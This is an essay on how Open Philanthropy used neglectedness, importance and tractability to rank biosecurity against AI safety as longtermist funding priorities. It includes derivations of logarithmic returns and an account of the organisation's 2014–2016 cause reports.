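# Neglectedness and the Longtermist Choice Between Biosecurity and AI Safety

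## The funder, the two causes and the question

Open Philanthropy is an American grant-making organisation that became, in the mid-2010s, the largest funder of work on risks to humanity's long-term future. Its staff chose which problems to fund by comparing them on importance, neglectedness and tractability, meaning roughly how much is at stake, how little others are already doing, and how far extra effort would help. Two of the problems they chose were biosecurity, which concerns pandemics and biological weapons, and AI safety, which concerns the disasters that advanced artificial intelligence might cause. According to a common account of those years, AI safety got priority for funding because it was more neglected, as governments already paid for biosecurity and hardly anyone paid for AI safety.

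### Longtermism and global catastrophic risk

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a leading moral priority today. It developed largely within effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to try to do the most good. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) traces the view to the argument that, if every life counts equally, the trillions of people who may yet be born outweigh the billions now alive. Critics define it more harshly. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes it as the idea that far-future effects should dominate present concerns, so that the probability of human extinction matters more than building a hospital.

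Extinction matters especially in this outlook because humanity could not recover from it. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million people, or 3 to 5% of the world's population, but the survivors carried on. An event that killed everyone would also prevent all later generations from existing. *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Beckstead, 2015) describes a strict school of thought which holds that humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction, so preventing extinction matters overwhelmingly more than preventing lesser catastrophes.

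Beckstead, who worked on these risks at Open Philanthropy, rejected that conclusion while accepting the moral weight of the far future. He argued that nobody can be confident that progress would resume after a disaster that killed hundreds of millions, because the world has almost no experience of such disasters and historians do not agree on what caused the scientific and economic progress of the last few centuries. Such disasters also seem far more likely than extinction. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pandemic killing hundreds of millions is a hundred times as likely as one killing everybody. The two would then threaten the long run equally if civilisation had a 1% chance of never recovering from the smaller one.

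Open Philanthropy's definition of a global catastrophic risk follows this reasoning. It covers any risk bad enough to change humanity's long-term course for the worse, from a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of living standards to the end of industrial civilisation or extinction.

Beckstead made one exception, for AI, where he thought his argument was most debatable. He quoted his colleague Luke Muehlhauser, who argued that people in stocked bunkers might survive a nuclear war or an engineered virus, but a hostile superintelligence could search for them. Anyone who accepts this point and cares most about extinction has a reason to put AI ahead of biosecurity, even before considering how much is spent on each.

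### Open Philanthropy

The organisation began inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. In 2011 Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, asked GiveWell for advice while setting up a foundation, Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the meeting led to GiveWell Labs, a joint project on what someone with millions or billions of dollars should fund to do the most good. GiveWell continued to recommend charities with a proven record in global health, while the Labs staff could look at any cause. In 2013 the Labs staff began to explore global catastrophic risks.

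The project has changed its name three times. It became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. Karnofsky (2014), in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, explained that "open" meant open to many possible causes and open about the work. The name was only a brand at first, and the staff still worked for GiveWell or Good Ventures. The project became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and shortened its name to Open Philanthropy in late 2019. It has been called Coefficient Giving since 18 November 2025.

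Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that early on, the organization's staff published notes from nearly every conversation they had with experts. They also published their rankings of causes and their disagreements about them, so historians of the subject can compare the common account with what the people involved wrote at the time.

For most of its history, the organisation described itself as outsourced staff for Good Ventures. A handful of researchers advised on one very large fortune, in a field with few other donors. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) gives rough estimates for 2019. Donors who identified with effective altruism gave about $416 million to all causes, including some $260 million through Open Philanthropy. The other donors gave perhaps $30 million in total to longtermist causes and to building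 the movement.

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, saw a danger in this. He told MIT Technology Review that a few key funders with "a very particular ideology" select, knowingly or not, for the ideas that appeal to them, and that researchers learn to speak their language. The funder, Coefficient Giving, has since conceded part of the point. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes its own share of AI safety philanthropy as concentrated and asks other donors to correct its blind spots. It gives the example of staff being slow to act on their view that better AI models had made technical safety research more valuable. The imbalance remains large. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in 2026, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025 at about $400 million, against $60 million from Longview Philanthropy,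 the next largest source.

Open Philanthropy was never a purely longtermist funder, and much of its money still goes to global health. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced new commitments that bring the total for GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion over three years. Biosecurity and AI safety have competed for attention within one part of a larger, steeply growing budget.

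### What the two causes cover

Biosecurity is work against natural pandemics, laboratory accidents and biological weapons. Berger's 2014 post, *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, also included biotechnology research that people could misuse. Berger, now the organisation's chief executive, thought that natural pandemics, especially influenza, were the greatest threat at the time and that new biotechnology might bring greater ones later. He liked the cause partly because it combined likely present dangers with more speculative future ones.

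Longtermists are interested in only a small part of biosecurity. In *Biosecurity as an EA Cause Area*, a talk on Open Philanthropy's thinking, Claire Zabel (2017) called this part "global catastrophic biological risks": events that could threaten civilisation as a whole. She meant events worse than either world war or the 1918 influenza, which would kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. Ebola and Zika are terrible for the people they strike, she said, but the evidence does not suggest that they could bring down civilisation. Anthrax could not easily do so either, because it harms people where someone releases it and does not spread from person to person. Her best guess was that deliberate attacks posed the largest risk of this kind and natural outbreaks the smallest, partly because no natural disease has come close to ending civilisation in recent times. She added that many people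 in the field would disagree.

Any judgement of how neglected biosecurity is depends on where the line falls between catastrophic biological risk and ordinary public health, because the field as a whole can receive plenty of attention while the risks longtermists care about receive almost none. A hospital's plan for a bad influenza season counts as biosecurity in the broad sense, but it may do little against a virus engineered to overwhelm every hospital at once. Zabel considered it an open question how much the two kinds of work overlap. She said that persuading governments to take biological threats seriously might help equally with small and large outbreaks, while drugs and vaccines against engineered pathogens would more likely help only with the largest. She also reported that until very recently people in biosecurity had treated talk of more than a million deaths as something of a taboo.

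AI safety is technical and policy work meant to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophe through accidents or misuse. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, distinguish it from AI ethics, a neighbouring field concerned mainly with bias, transparency and the distribution of power. One of the first AI safety organisations, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opened in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. It turned to the dangers in 2005, after its staff concluded that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity. A small group of private donors paid for the early work.

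In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen name the outcomes that worry the funder most. Someone might use AI to design a pathogen or entrench an authoritarian government, people might lose control of AI agents they had entrusted with important decisions, or change might happen so fast that a military crisis escalates by accident. The AI-designed pathogen belongs to both causes, so a grant to guard against it could be counted under either.

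Open Philanthropy coined the term "transformative AI", which *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky wrote that a system would probably qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology with effects on that scale, or if it could do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016 for about what human workers cost. AI-based surveillance or weapons would also count if they drove a change of the same size. The system need not resemble a human mind or match people at everything. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more.

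### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Lead poisoning, a cause the funder took up later, illustrates the three criteria with a more familiar problem than a pandemic or a superintelligence. The figures come from the essay in which Coefficient Giving (2025) announced its new name.

Importance is how much good solving a problem would do, which depends on how many it affects and how badly. For example, lead in paint, spices and other everyday products contributes to about a million deaths a year, similar to the toll of malaria or tuberculosis, and it damages the minds of many who survive.

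Neglectedness is how few resources already go to a problem; its opposite is crowdedness. Other things being equal, an additional dollar achieves more when a problem has received less funding. For example, before the funder and its partners set up a dedicated fund in 2024, philanthropists spent $10 to 15 million a year on lead exposure, less than 1% of the funding for malaria or tuberculosis.

Tractability is how much of a problem would go away if the resources devoted to it grew by a given proportion. A 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric in Bangladesh. The food safety authority acted, and a later study found that lead in people's blood had fallen by roughly 30%.

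A funder who uses neglectedness has to decide whose resources to count. The 2025 essay counts only philanthropic money. On that measure biosecurity was neglected too. Berger knew of only one American foundation active in the field in 2014, at a low level, while the United States government spent about $5 billion a year. He thought it worth distinguishing philanthropic from government money because foundations and governments work under different incentives, and because a small philanthropic grant might influence how a government spends a much larger sum. The contrast between a crowded biosecurity field and an empty AI safety field therefore depends heavily on including public money.

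### The common account

The common account of how AI overtook biosecurity starts from real differences between the two fields. Biosecurity had government programmes and the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that bans developing or possessing biological weapons. *Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk* contrasts countries' mandatory standards for reporting disease to well-known bodies with the lack of any international law against recklessly developing or deliberately misusing dangerous AI. Berger and Oehlsen recall that few philanthropists were working on AI safety when Open Philanthropy began doing so in 2015. On the common account, a funder looking for neglected problems saw that biosecurity was established and AI safety had almost no one in it, so it moved its money to AI safety.

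Berger ranked biosecurity first and AI third in 2014, when the $5 billion of government spending was already known. Crowding did not keep biosecurity from the top of his list then, so crowding alone does not explain why AI later rose past it.

Neglectedness may have decided the ranking, but it may also have been one consideration among several, or a condition that both causes met and that therefore could not separate them. Karnofsky's 2016 post suggests that importance mattered more. He wrote that AI would probably still have been a focus area if he had not believed in a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, but that this belief was important to ranking AI so high.

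The ranking of the two causes can change without biosecurity losing money, because a growing budget can let a new programme expand quickly while an older one also expands. 80,000 Hours estimated that donors in effective altruism provided $41 million for biosecurity and $40 million for AI in 2019, which is hard to reconcile with a large movement of money out of biosecurity.

Another question is what people took the ranking to mean. Ranking causes by where the next dollar does most good can give the opposite order from ranking them by probability and harm. In October 2025, for example, Ajeya put the existential risk from AI at roughly 20 to 30% and the risk from biology at 1 to 3% in *Ajeya's quick takes*, a series of posts on a forum for effective altruists. Yet she advised a number of generalists to leave AI safety for biosecurity, because biosecurity had become much more neglected and offered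 plenty of straightforward work. A reader who took her advice as a ranking of dangers would wrongly conclude that she thought biology was the greater risk. People in the mid-2010s made the same mistake in the other direction if they heard that the next dollar should go to AI and concluded that engineered pandemics were a minor threat.

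## How existing spending enters the value of the next dollar

Donors tend to take the best opportunities first, so a dollar that enters a field after a billion others will usually achieve less than one that enters after a million. Open Philanthropy treated this as one consideration among several when it compared causes. The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours quantified this effect in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Under its method, if two problems match in importance and tractability, the one with a tenth of the spending gets ten times the priority.

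### From a list of qualities to a formula

Open Philanthropy's *Strategic Cause Selection*, a May 2012 blog post from the GiveWell Labs period, listed four qualities of a good cause: the world falls far short of what it could be, the people who would benefit lack the money or political power to bring about the change themselves, few other strong philanthropists are active, and those who are active are getting good results. The staff discussed a philanthropist who avoided global health on the grounds that the Gates Foundation was probably finding most of the best opportunities there. They thought this was partly right, but if a capable funder keeps finding excellent projects, a newcomer may find some too. The presence of other funders could therefore count for a cause as well as against it.

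Karnofsky (2013), in *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)*, named seven causes for deeper study, chosen for a strong mix of importance and "lack of current philanthropic presence, at least in some respect", and for what the staff might learn from them. Geoengineering research first caught the staff's attention because funders gave it so little compared with other responses to climate change. Malaria control made the list despite its large budget because some parts of the field lacked money, and even a well-funded activity such as handing out bed nets could give strong returns.

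In *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (May 2014), Karnofsky set out importance, tractability and crowdedness as separate criteria. He compared crowdedness to "room for more funding", GiveWell's term for whether a charity could put more donations to good use. He warned that the staff could judge all three criteria only roughly, and that the criteria overlapped. For example, an uncrowded cause may be more tractable because gaps in existing work give a newcomer more reason to hope for progress. Crowdedness could mean public attention, money from interest groups or money from philanthropists, and a field could have plenty of one and little of another.

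Karnofsky looked for causes that stood out on at least one criterion and compared well on the other two with causes that stood out on the same criterion, rather than multiplying the criteria together. A cause of enormous importance could therefore be chosen without being unusually neglected, as long as equally important causes were no more neglected. Open Philanthropy described a similarly flexible approach in its later account of its methods. Open Philanthropy looks for causes strong on "some combination" of the criteria and, all else equal, prefers those that get less attention, particularly from other major philanthropists.

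80,000 Hours developed the criteria further with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. In February 2017, 80,000 Hours (2017) stopped scoring tractability by qualitative judgement and defined it as the percentage of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve. This definition made the three criteria quantities that could be multiplied together.

### The three-factor product

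80,000 Hours calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability". *Against neglectedness*, a critical essay on a forum for effective altruists, writes out the three terms as follows:

- Importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness cancels "% of the problem solved" from the first two and "% increase in resources" from the last two. The result is good done ÷ extra dollar, which is what a donor wants to know.

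Suppose, with invented figures, that solving a problem would save 100,000 lives, that the world spends $10 million a year on it, and that doubling this sum would solve 10% of it. An extra $100,000 is a 1% increase in spending, which would solve about 0.1% of the problem and save about 100 lives. If the world already spent $1 billion a year and nothing else differed, the same $100,000 would be an increase of only 0.01% and would save about one life.

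The formula is true by definition because its units cancel, so it cannot show that crowded problems are poor places for money. The billion-dollar problem came out a hundred times worse only because the example assumed that doubling spending would still solve 10% of it. If a doubling solved a larger share, this higher tractability would offset some or all of the difference. The claim that existing spending lowers the value of the next dollar therefore also assumes that tractability stays roughly constant as spending grows.

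This assumption is the same as saying that returns are logarithmic. Write S for the importance of the problem, R for the resources already devoted to it, and k for a constant that measures how readily it yields to effort. The total benefit is then

B(R) = S · k · ln R

and the value of the next dollar is the slope of this curve:

dB/dR = S · k / R

When spending is ten times as high, the next dollar is worth a tenth as much. Doubling spending always adds S · k · ln 2, or about 0.69 · S · k, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* works in the other direction, deriving logarithmic progress from constant importance and tractability.

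Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) reports that cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis and receives roughly 100 times as much research funding. If deaths are a fair measure of S and k is the same for both diseases, then under the formula the next research dollar is worth about 12 times as much for tuberculosis as for cancer.

A reply to *Against neglectedness* pointed out that the 80,000 Hours product gives a slightly wrong value for the next dollar, because it averages over a doubling of spending. In the reply's example, villagers who have already received $2,000 each would gain 5 units of wellbeing from another $2,000. The product therefore implies a gain of 2.5 units from the next $1,000, but the true gain is 3, because the first $1,000 does more good than the second. If returns are logarithmic, the error matters little for rankings, because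 it lowers the estimated value of the next dollar by the same 31% for every problem.

### Why returns might be logarithmic

The fullest case for logarithmic returns comes from a series of essays that Owen Cotton-Barratt introduced in *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (2014) as work for the Global Priorities Project. The series begins with a single problem that yields no benefit until someone has spent enough to solve it. Cotton-Barratt calls the required sum the problem's difficulty and is interested in cases where nobody knows it even to within a factor of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor, creating a machine superintelligence and writing down a concrete description of human values.

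Someone this ignorant has little reason to think the difficulty lies between $1 million and $10 million rather than between $10 million and $100 million, so Cotton-Barratt suggests spreading the probability evenly over a logarithmic scale, at least across the plausible range. If the difficulty lies somewhere between $1 million and $1 billion, each tenfold step has a one-third chance of containing it. Going from $1 million to $10 million costs $9 million, while going from $100 million to $1 billion costs $900 million, a hundred times as much for the same chance of success.

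If spending z dollars has not solved the problem, and solving it would plausibly take at most y dollars in total, the chance that one more dollar solves it is 1 / (z · ln(y/z)). A Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very hard cases, gives α/z instead, where α is a constant that sets the thickness of the tail. In both cases the chance is roughly inversely proportional to the money already spent.

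Cotton-Barratt makes a separate argument for causes that contain many problems, as most do. Suppose a field has about as many problems that cost $1 million each as problems that cost $10 million each, and the expensive ones are no more valuable on average. Solving all the $10 million problems then costs ten times as much as solving all the $1 million ones and does the same amount of good. He found roughly logarithmic returns both when researchers always chose the problem with the best ratio of benefit to cost and when they knew nothing and worked on every problem at once.

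The fit was looser in the case of ignorance. One spreadsheet model had 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. Doubling total investment from 1,000 to 2,000 units should have halved the marginal return, but the return fell by a factor of only 1.4. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) reports that data on drug approvals, industrial experience curves, quality of life and the history of research support the prediction. This evidence is more useful for established fields than for new ones, because he expected the approximation to fail particularly at the beginning and end of a field. AI safety was near its beginning when Open Philanthropy took it up.

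Cotton-Barratt then calculated that an extra dollar is worth k · B / z to a sole funder who can pay for research either now or a year later, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner. He noticed that B corresponds to importance, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability. He had not set out to reproduce these three criteria, and he took the match as some evidence that they were sound. When other funders will keep paying whatever a donor does, an extra dollar mainly brings the solution sooner, and annual spending replaces the total spent so far.

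His model also suggests that tractability may matter less than the other two criteria. In it, k is p / ln(y/z), where z is total spending so far and p is the chance of success by the time spending reaches y. For nuclear fusion, he supposed annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its current level. An extra dollar then returns about $22. If a 50% chance required 10,000 times the current level, the estimate would fall only to about $11, because the logarithm reduces a hundredfold error about difficulty to a twofold error in the result. He made exceptions for problems that are probably impossible, such as building a perpetual motion machine, and for those that are certainly far from a solution, such as sending people to other stars.

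*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Suppose each doubling of resources solves 10% of a problem. A problem one-tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same progress. Few solvable problems are that hard, and the essay estimates that tractability usually varies by two to three orders of magnitude.

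Existing spending varies widely between causes. According to 80,000 Hours, global health receives about $300 billion a year, while efforts against factory farming receive under $100 million. Anyone who accepts logarithmic returns and has only a vague idea of tractability will therefore rely heavily on neglectedness to distinguish between causes.

### Scores and the rule of direct effort

80,000 Hours scores the quantities on a logarithmic scale because they vary so much. Two points represent a factor of ten, so adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the quantities.

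| Score | Neglectedness: direct spending per year | Tractability: share solved by doubling direct effort |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | $100,000 or less | – |
| 10 | $1 million | – |
| 8 | $10 million | 100% |
| 6 | $100 million | 10% |
| 4 | $1 billion | 1% |
| 2 | $10 billion | 0.1% |
| 0 | $100 billion | 0.01% |

On the importance scale, a problem scores 16 if solving it would cut the risk of extinction by 10% and 14 if it would cut the risk by 1%. A problem with $10 million of spending scores four points more for neglectedness than one with $1 billion. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is the better choice if its total score is at least four points higher, and regards a gap of three or less as a close call. A hundredfold difference in spending can therefore settle a comparison, but only if the importance and tractability scores are close.

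80,000 Hours applies the scores cautiously. It assumes that every problem receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise, because some obscure group is usually working on it. Its total scores sometimes imply that one problem is 10,000 times better to work on than another, but it does not believe the real differences are that large.

The spending column covers only direct effort, the work of people who are deliberately trying to solve the problem. Indirect effort helps solve the problem while serving some other purpose. For example, few institutes study how to prevent the causes of ageing, but biomedical research as a whole answers many related questions, and 80,000 Hours thinks most progress on ageing probably comes from this indirect work.

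80,000 Hours leaves indirect work out of its neglectedness score because that work is hard to measure and its usefulness is hard to judge. This makes ageing look highly neglected, and 80,000 Hours corrects for the omission under tractability. If other researchers have already tried many of the promising approaches, doubling the small direct effort will solve less of the problem, and the tractability score should fall.

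To see the size of the correction, suppose that organisations devoted to a problem spend $100 million a year on it, and others spend $900 million on work that helps incidentally. Suppose also that an indirect dollar helps as much as a direct one, and that doubling the whole $1 billion would solve 10% of the problem. Doubling only the direct spending would raise the total to $1.1 billion, which under logarithmic returns would solve about 1.4% of the problem.

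| What the scorer does | Neglectedness | Tractability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts all spending and imagines doubling all of it | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Counts direct spending and imagines doubling only that | 6 | 4.3 | 10.3 |
| Counts direct spending but imagines doubling everything | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Counts all spending but imagines doubling only the direct part | 4 | 4.3 | 8.3 |

The two consistent methods give almost the same answer. They differ by 0.3 because returns diminish less over a 10% increase than over a doubling. A scorer who counts only direct spending and forgets to lower tractability reaches 12, which makes the problem look about ten times as good as it is. The opposite mistake counts the same $900 million against the problem twice and makes it look about seven times worse than it is.

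The answer depends heavily on how useful the indirect work is. If an indirect dollar helps only a tenth as much as a direct one, the $900 million counts as $90 million, and doubling the direct effort solves about 6% of the problem. The sum is then about 11.6. A score of 12 would be right if the indirect spending achieved nothing. In biosecurity the indirect spending includes much of ordinary public health, and in AI safety it includes companies' work to make their products reliable. Comparing the two causes therefore requires judging how much each kind of work reduces the risk of catastrophe.

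### Small fields, hard problems and narrow definitions

In a very small field, an extra dollar may be worth more than the one before it, because a good deal of groundwork may be needed before anyone can tell which projects are promising. *Against neglectedness* adds that a new organisation may need quick results to justify its existence, while an established one can take more risks. 80,000 Hours thinks returns might increase at very small scales but is unsure, because early work also produces information. The first attempts at a problem could reveal that it is easier than people expect.

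A large donor to a small field faces another difficulty, because the donation itself makes the field less neglected. Suppose one field receives $1 million a year and another receives $1 billion, with equal importance and tractability. The next dollar is worth 1,000 times as much in the small field. But if the donor gives $10 million, the benefit is S · k · ln 11 in the small field and S · k · ln 1.01 in the large one, a ratio of about 240. The small field is still far better, but a donor who looked only at the first dollar would overstate its advantage by a factor of about four.

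The essay also describes "clustered value" problems, where work yields almost nothing until the solution is complete. Its examples are eliminating an infectious disease and, if any deviation from perfect programming could still be disastrous, making AI friendly. It argues that diminishing returns are largely irrelevant to these problems, since somebody has to do all the work and every part contributes equally.

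This holds if people know how much work the problem needs. In Cotton-Barratt's model of a single problem, partial progress also has no value, yet the expected value of a dollar falls as spending rises, because nobody knows how much work is needed. He allows for exceptions where part of the cost is predictable. For instance, the first million dollars towards vaccinating the whole world could not finish the job, so doubling it would barely change the chance of success.

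Problems can also lack money for good reasons. Ageing accounts for almost two-thirds of ill health worldwide, but few people work on preventing its causes, partly because many scientists think this is very hard to do. 80,000 Hours says that neglectedness is a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons, and suggests asking why markets, governments and other donors have not dealt with it. It considers one particularly important bad reason to be that other people do not value what the work would achieve. It thinks society greatly undervalues future generations, which would give longtermists an unusual number of good opportunities.

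*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024, *Journal of Economic Perspectives*) offers a similar test. Oehlsen, then managing director of Open Philanthropy, looks for people whom political systems underrepresent, such as would-be immigrants and residents of poor countries. In the three-factor product, a good reason for neglect should lower the tractability score. This safeguard fails if the scorer assumes tractability varies little between problems and does not investigate it.

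How a problem is defined can also change its score. 80,000 Hours notes that malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole, because it is an especially promising part of it, and that a motivated person could make a problem look better by redrawing its boundaries. Narrowing a problem does no harm if the scorer narrows its importance and spending together. Each of ten equal parts of a problem has a tenth of the importance and a tenth of the spending, so the value of the next dollar does not change.

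The error comes from pairing the importance of a broad problem with the spending on a narrow one. A scorer who counts all deaths from infectious disease but only the money aimed at engineered pandemics will make biosecurity look much more neglected than it is. Limiting both figures to catastrophic risks is consistent, but ordinary public health then becomes indirect effort, which the scorer has to account for when estimating tractability.

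### *Against neglectedness* and later work

*Against neglectedness* argued that the formula breaks down if nobody works on a problem, because any contribution is then an infinite percentage increase. One respondent agreed but thought this rarely mattered, since most people add only a little to what already exists. The essay also objected that the middle terms are arbitrary because they cancel, so anything could replace them, including the number of dragons in Westeros. The same respondent answered that splitting up good done per dollar helps because people find the separate terms easier to estimate and compare. This practical defence fails wherever someone can estimate the effect of the next dollar directly.

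The essay mainly objected to how people used neglectedness. The 80,000 Hours profile of climate change, for example, listed the United States government's spending of roughly $8 billion a year on the problem as an argument against working on it. The essay's author had also repeatedly heard people dismiss climate change merely because it was "not very neglected". Total spending can mislead even as a measure of effort. Some climate activists promote nuclear power and others oppose it, and the formula counts both campaigns as resources devoted to the problem even if they cancel each other out.

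One defender of the criterion argued that in a crowded field somebody else would probably have done the work anyway. The essay's author replied that this depends on the share of the necessary work already being done, not on the number of people doing it. A person is less replaceable in a field that is one-third full than in one that is half full, even if the first employs far more people. The author also wondered whether a crowd might be a good sign, since rational people would gather where the work was worthwhile. Another participant answered that people choose much more carefully within a cause than between causes.

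The essay argued that people should give more weight to personal fit, because a few unusual individuals solve a disproportionate share of problems. A reply from 80,000 Hours noted that its scores for personal fit could already change a comparison by a factor of up to 100. The reply also proposed measuring effective resources as the square root of money times the square root of talent. Under this measure, more money increases how much each additional worker adds to effective resources. But if benefits are logarithmic in effective resources, the value of another worker depends only on how many workers there are, regardless of funding. On this view, another donor can add little to a well-funded field while another researcher adds a lot, because few people work in it.

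In a later exchange, the respondent from 80,000 Hours thought that such objections probably narrowed the gap between AI safety and climate change without reversing their order. The organisation's overall judgement already put the two closer together than a naive use of the formula would. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a draft from October 2025, argues that many of the criticisms apply to the informal version, where people treat neglectedness as a virtue in itself, and not to the formal product. That is a fair defence of the formula, but anyone who rejects a cause simply because governments already fund it is using the informal version, since the formal one does not rule out a crowded problem whose tractability is high enough.

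Oehlsen gives neglectedness a smaller role. Her article covers Open Philanthropy's work on global health and wellbeing, not catastrophic risks, but it explains how the funder understood the criteria. They stand in for cost-effectiveness where a direct estimate would be too difficult or too prone to error, and they don't matter in themselves. A good estimate of what the next grant will achieve already includes the effect of other people's spending, so marking the cause down again for being crowded would count that effect twice.

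Oehlsen counts money that targets the same problem through channels Open Philanthropy might use, and usually leaves out private investment and basic research. She divides the total by the harm, which for lead exposure gives about 45 cents of philanthropy for each year of healthy life lost. She treats such a low ratio as a hint that others have overlooked easy opportunities, but adds that it is not evidence of whether progress is possible.

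Oehlsen writes that tractability is usually the hardest criterion for the staff to judge, and that many causes end up in a vague middle range. This helps explain why existing spending remains influential. A funder can usually estimate how much money a field receives, even when nobody can say what another million dollars would accomplish.

Coefficient Giving reports that over the past decade it has come to value importance significantly more relative to neglectedness and tractability. It relies somewhat less on tractability because a problem that looks hopeless in year two may become tractable by year five. It has found that the first dollars in a neglected field can go especially far, but it will also work in a crowded field if the problem is important enough.

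## What Open Philanthropy's reports said, 2014 to 2016

Open Philanthropy's staff put biosecurity ahead of AI safety in June 2014 and again in March 2015. By September 2015 the two were joint priorities, and in 2016 the organisation planned to give AI more senior staff time than any other cause.

### June 2014: biosecurity first, AI third

When Berger wrote his June 2014 post, the staff hoped to commit to one or more global catastrophic risks by the end of the year. He thought such risks were important and that, apart from climate change, few donors gave them much attention. He expected them to be hard to reduce, because humanity has little experience of them and a donor would struggle to know whether a grant had helped. He thought their importance and neglect outweighed their low tractability.

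Berger worried less about most natural hazards than about dangers that people create. Humans have existed for several hundred thousand years, which would be surprising if nature often came close to wiping them out. If they had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, for example, they would have had only about a 4% chance of lasting 300,000 years.

Berger left nuclear weapons off his shortlist because he considered the field more crowded, though they could do as much harm as his leading candidates. Philanthropists seemed to spend tens of millions of dollars a year on nuclear security. Apart from that and climate change, he knew of no catastrophic risk on which they spent more than single-digit millions. His shortlist was biosecurity, geoengineering and AI, and he guessed that each might carry a 1% or greater chance of extreme harm over the next 50 to 100 years. Because all three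 received very little philanthropic money, neglectedness helped Berger choose the shortlist but gave him little basis for ranking it.

Biosecurity would have come last of the three if total spending, including government money, had decided the order. Berger put geoengineering (large-scale technical intervention in the climate) second. The staff had found only about $10 million a year of support for geoengineering research worldwide, compared with the $5 billion the American government spent on biosecurity.

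Biosecurity came first partly because it combined present and future threats, and partly because there seemed to be useful work for a donor to do. Many of the people Berger consulted thought existing preparations were poor and that a new funder would have plenty of room to help. He did not yet know which projects to support.

Berger was unsure whether AI should rank even third. The AI investigation had started later than the others. Most academic AI researchers did not seem to regard powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk, and he was inclined to defer to them. But he had not seen credible researchers defend their lack of concern in a rigorous public assessment, and he thought a donor could usefully pay for one even if they turned out to be right. He guessed that AI would receive less money than biosecurity or geoengineering.

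Karnofsky added a note to the post saying he found AI more promising than Berger did, "to a fairly substantial degree". He accepted that there might be little useful work to do yet, but he thought the stakes justified trying even with a low chance of success. He knew of no well-resourced, full-time effort that drew substantially on mainstream computer scientists. He wanted to know whether researchers were inactive because they had good grounds for confidence, or even though action had a reasonable chance of helping. He guessed that they lacked good grounds, and he hoped to make AI a priority if so.

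Berger and Karnofsky both thought that AI risk was neglected. Berger took experts' lack of concern as evidence that the problem might not deserve attention, but Karnofsky suspected that most experts had never examined it.

### March 2015: is AI already crowded?

By March 2015 Open Philanthropy had dropped the idea of committing early to a few causes. It kept a longer list and aimed, within six months, to be close to making one "big bet", meaning a grant of at least $5 million or a full-time hire. Its highest priority among catastrophic risks was hiring a biosecurity specialist.

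Open Philanthropy's staff described biosecurity as the most threatening risk on their list, except possibly AI. They were fairly convinced there were real opportunities to improve preparedness. The Ebola outbreak in West Africa had drawn attention to the field and might bring in new money, but the staff would have been surprised if other funders had taken up most of the promising work.

Biosecurity also suited a specialist. Influencing government spending would require knowing the field well. Projects could help with natural pandemics soon and with engineered ones later, and someone had to compare benefits on these timescales. Potential grantees ranged from local bodies to international organisations and companies. The field's size therefore counted partly in its favour, because it gave a full-time employee enough to do. The staff considered AI safety too small a field to occupy a specialist.

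Open Philanthropy's staff had come to see AI as more important since the previous summer. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation concerned with threats to humanity's survival, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Howie Lempel, who worked on catastrophic risks, and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in computer science who advised the staff, attended for Open Philanthropy. An open letter that followed the conference called for research to keep AI systems "robust and beneficial". The staff took the letter as a sign that many people with relevant expertise saw real risks and thought useful research could begin.

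Elon Musk then committed $10 million to such research. Open Philanthropy now considered AI "highly important and worthy of investment", but its staff did not know how to judge how crowded the cause was or what opportunities would remain after Musk's gift.

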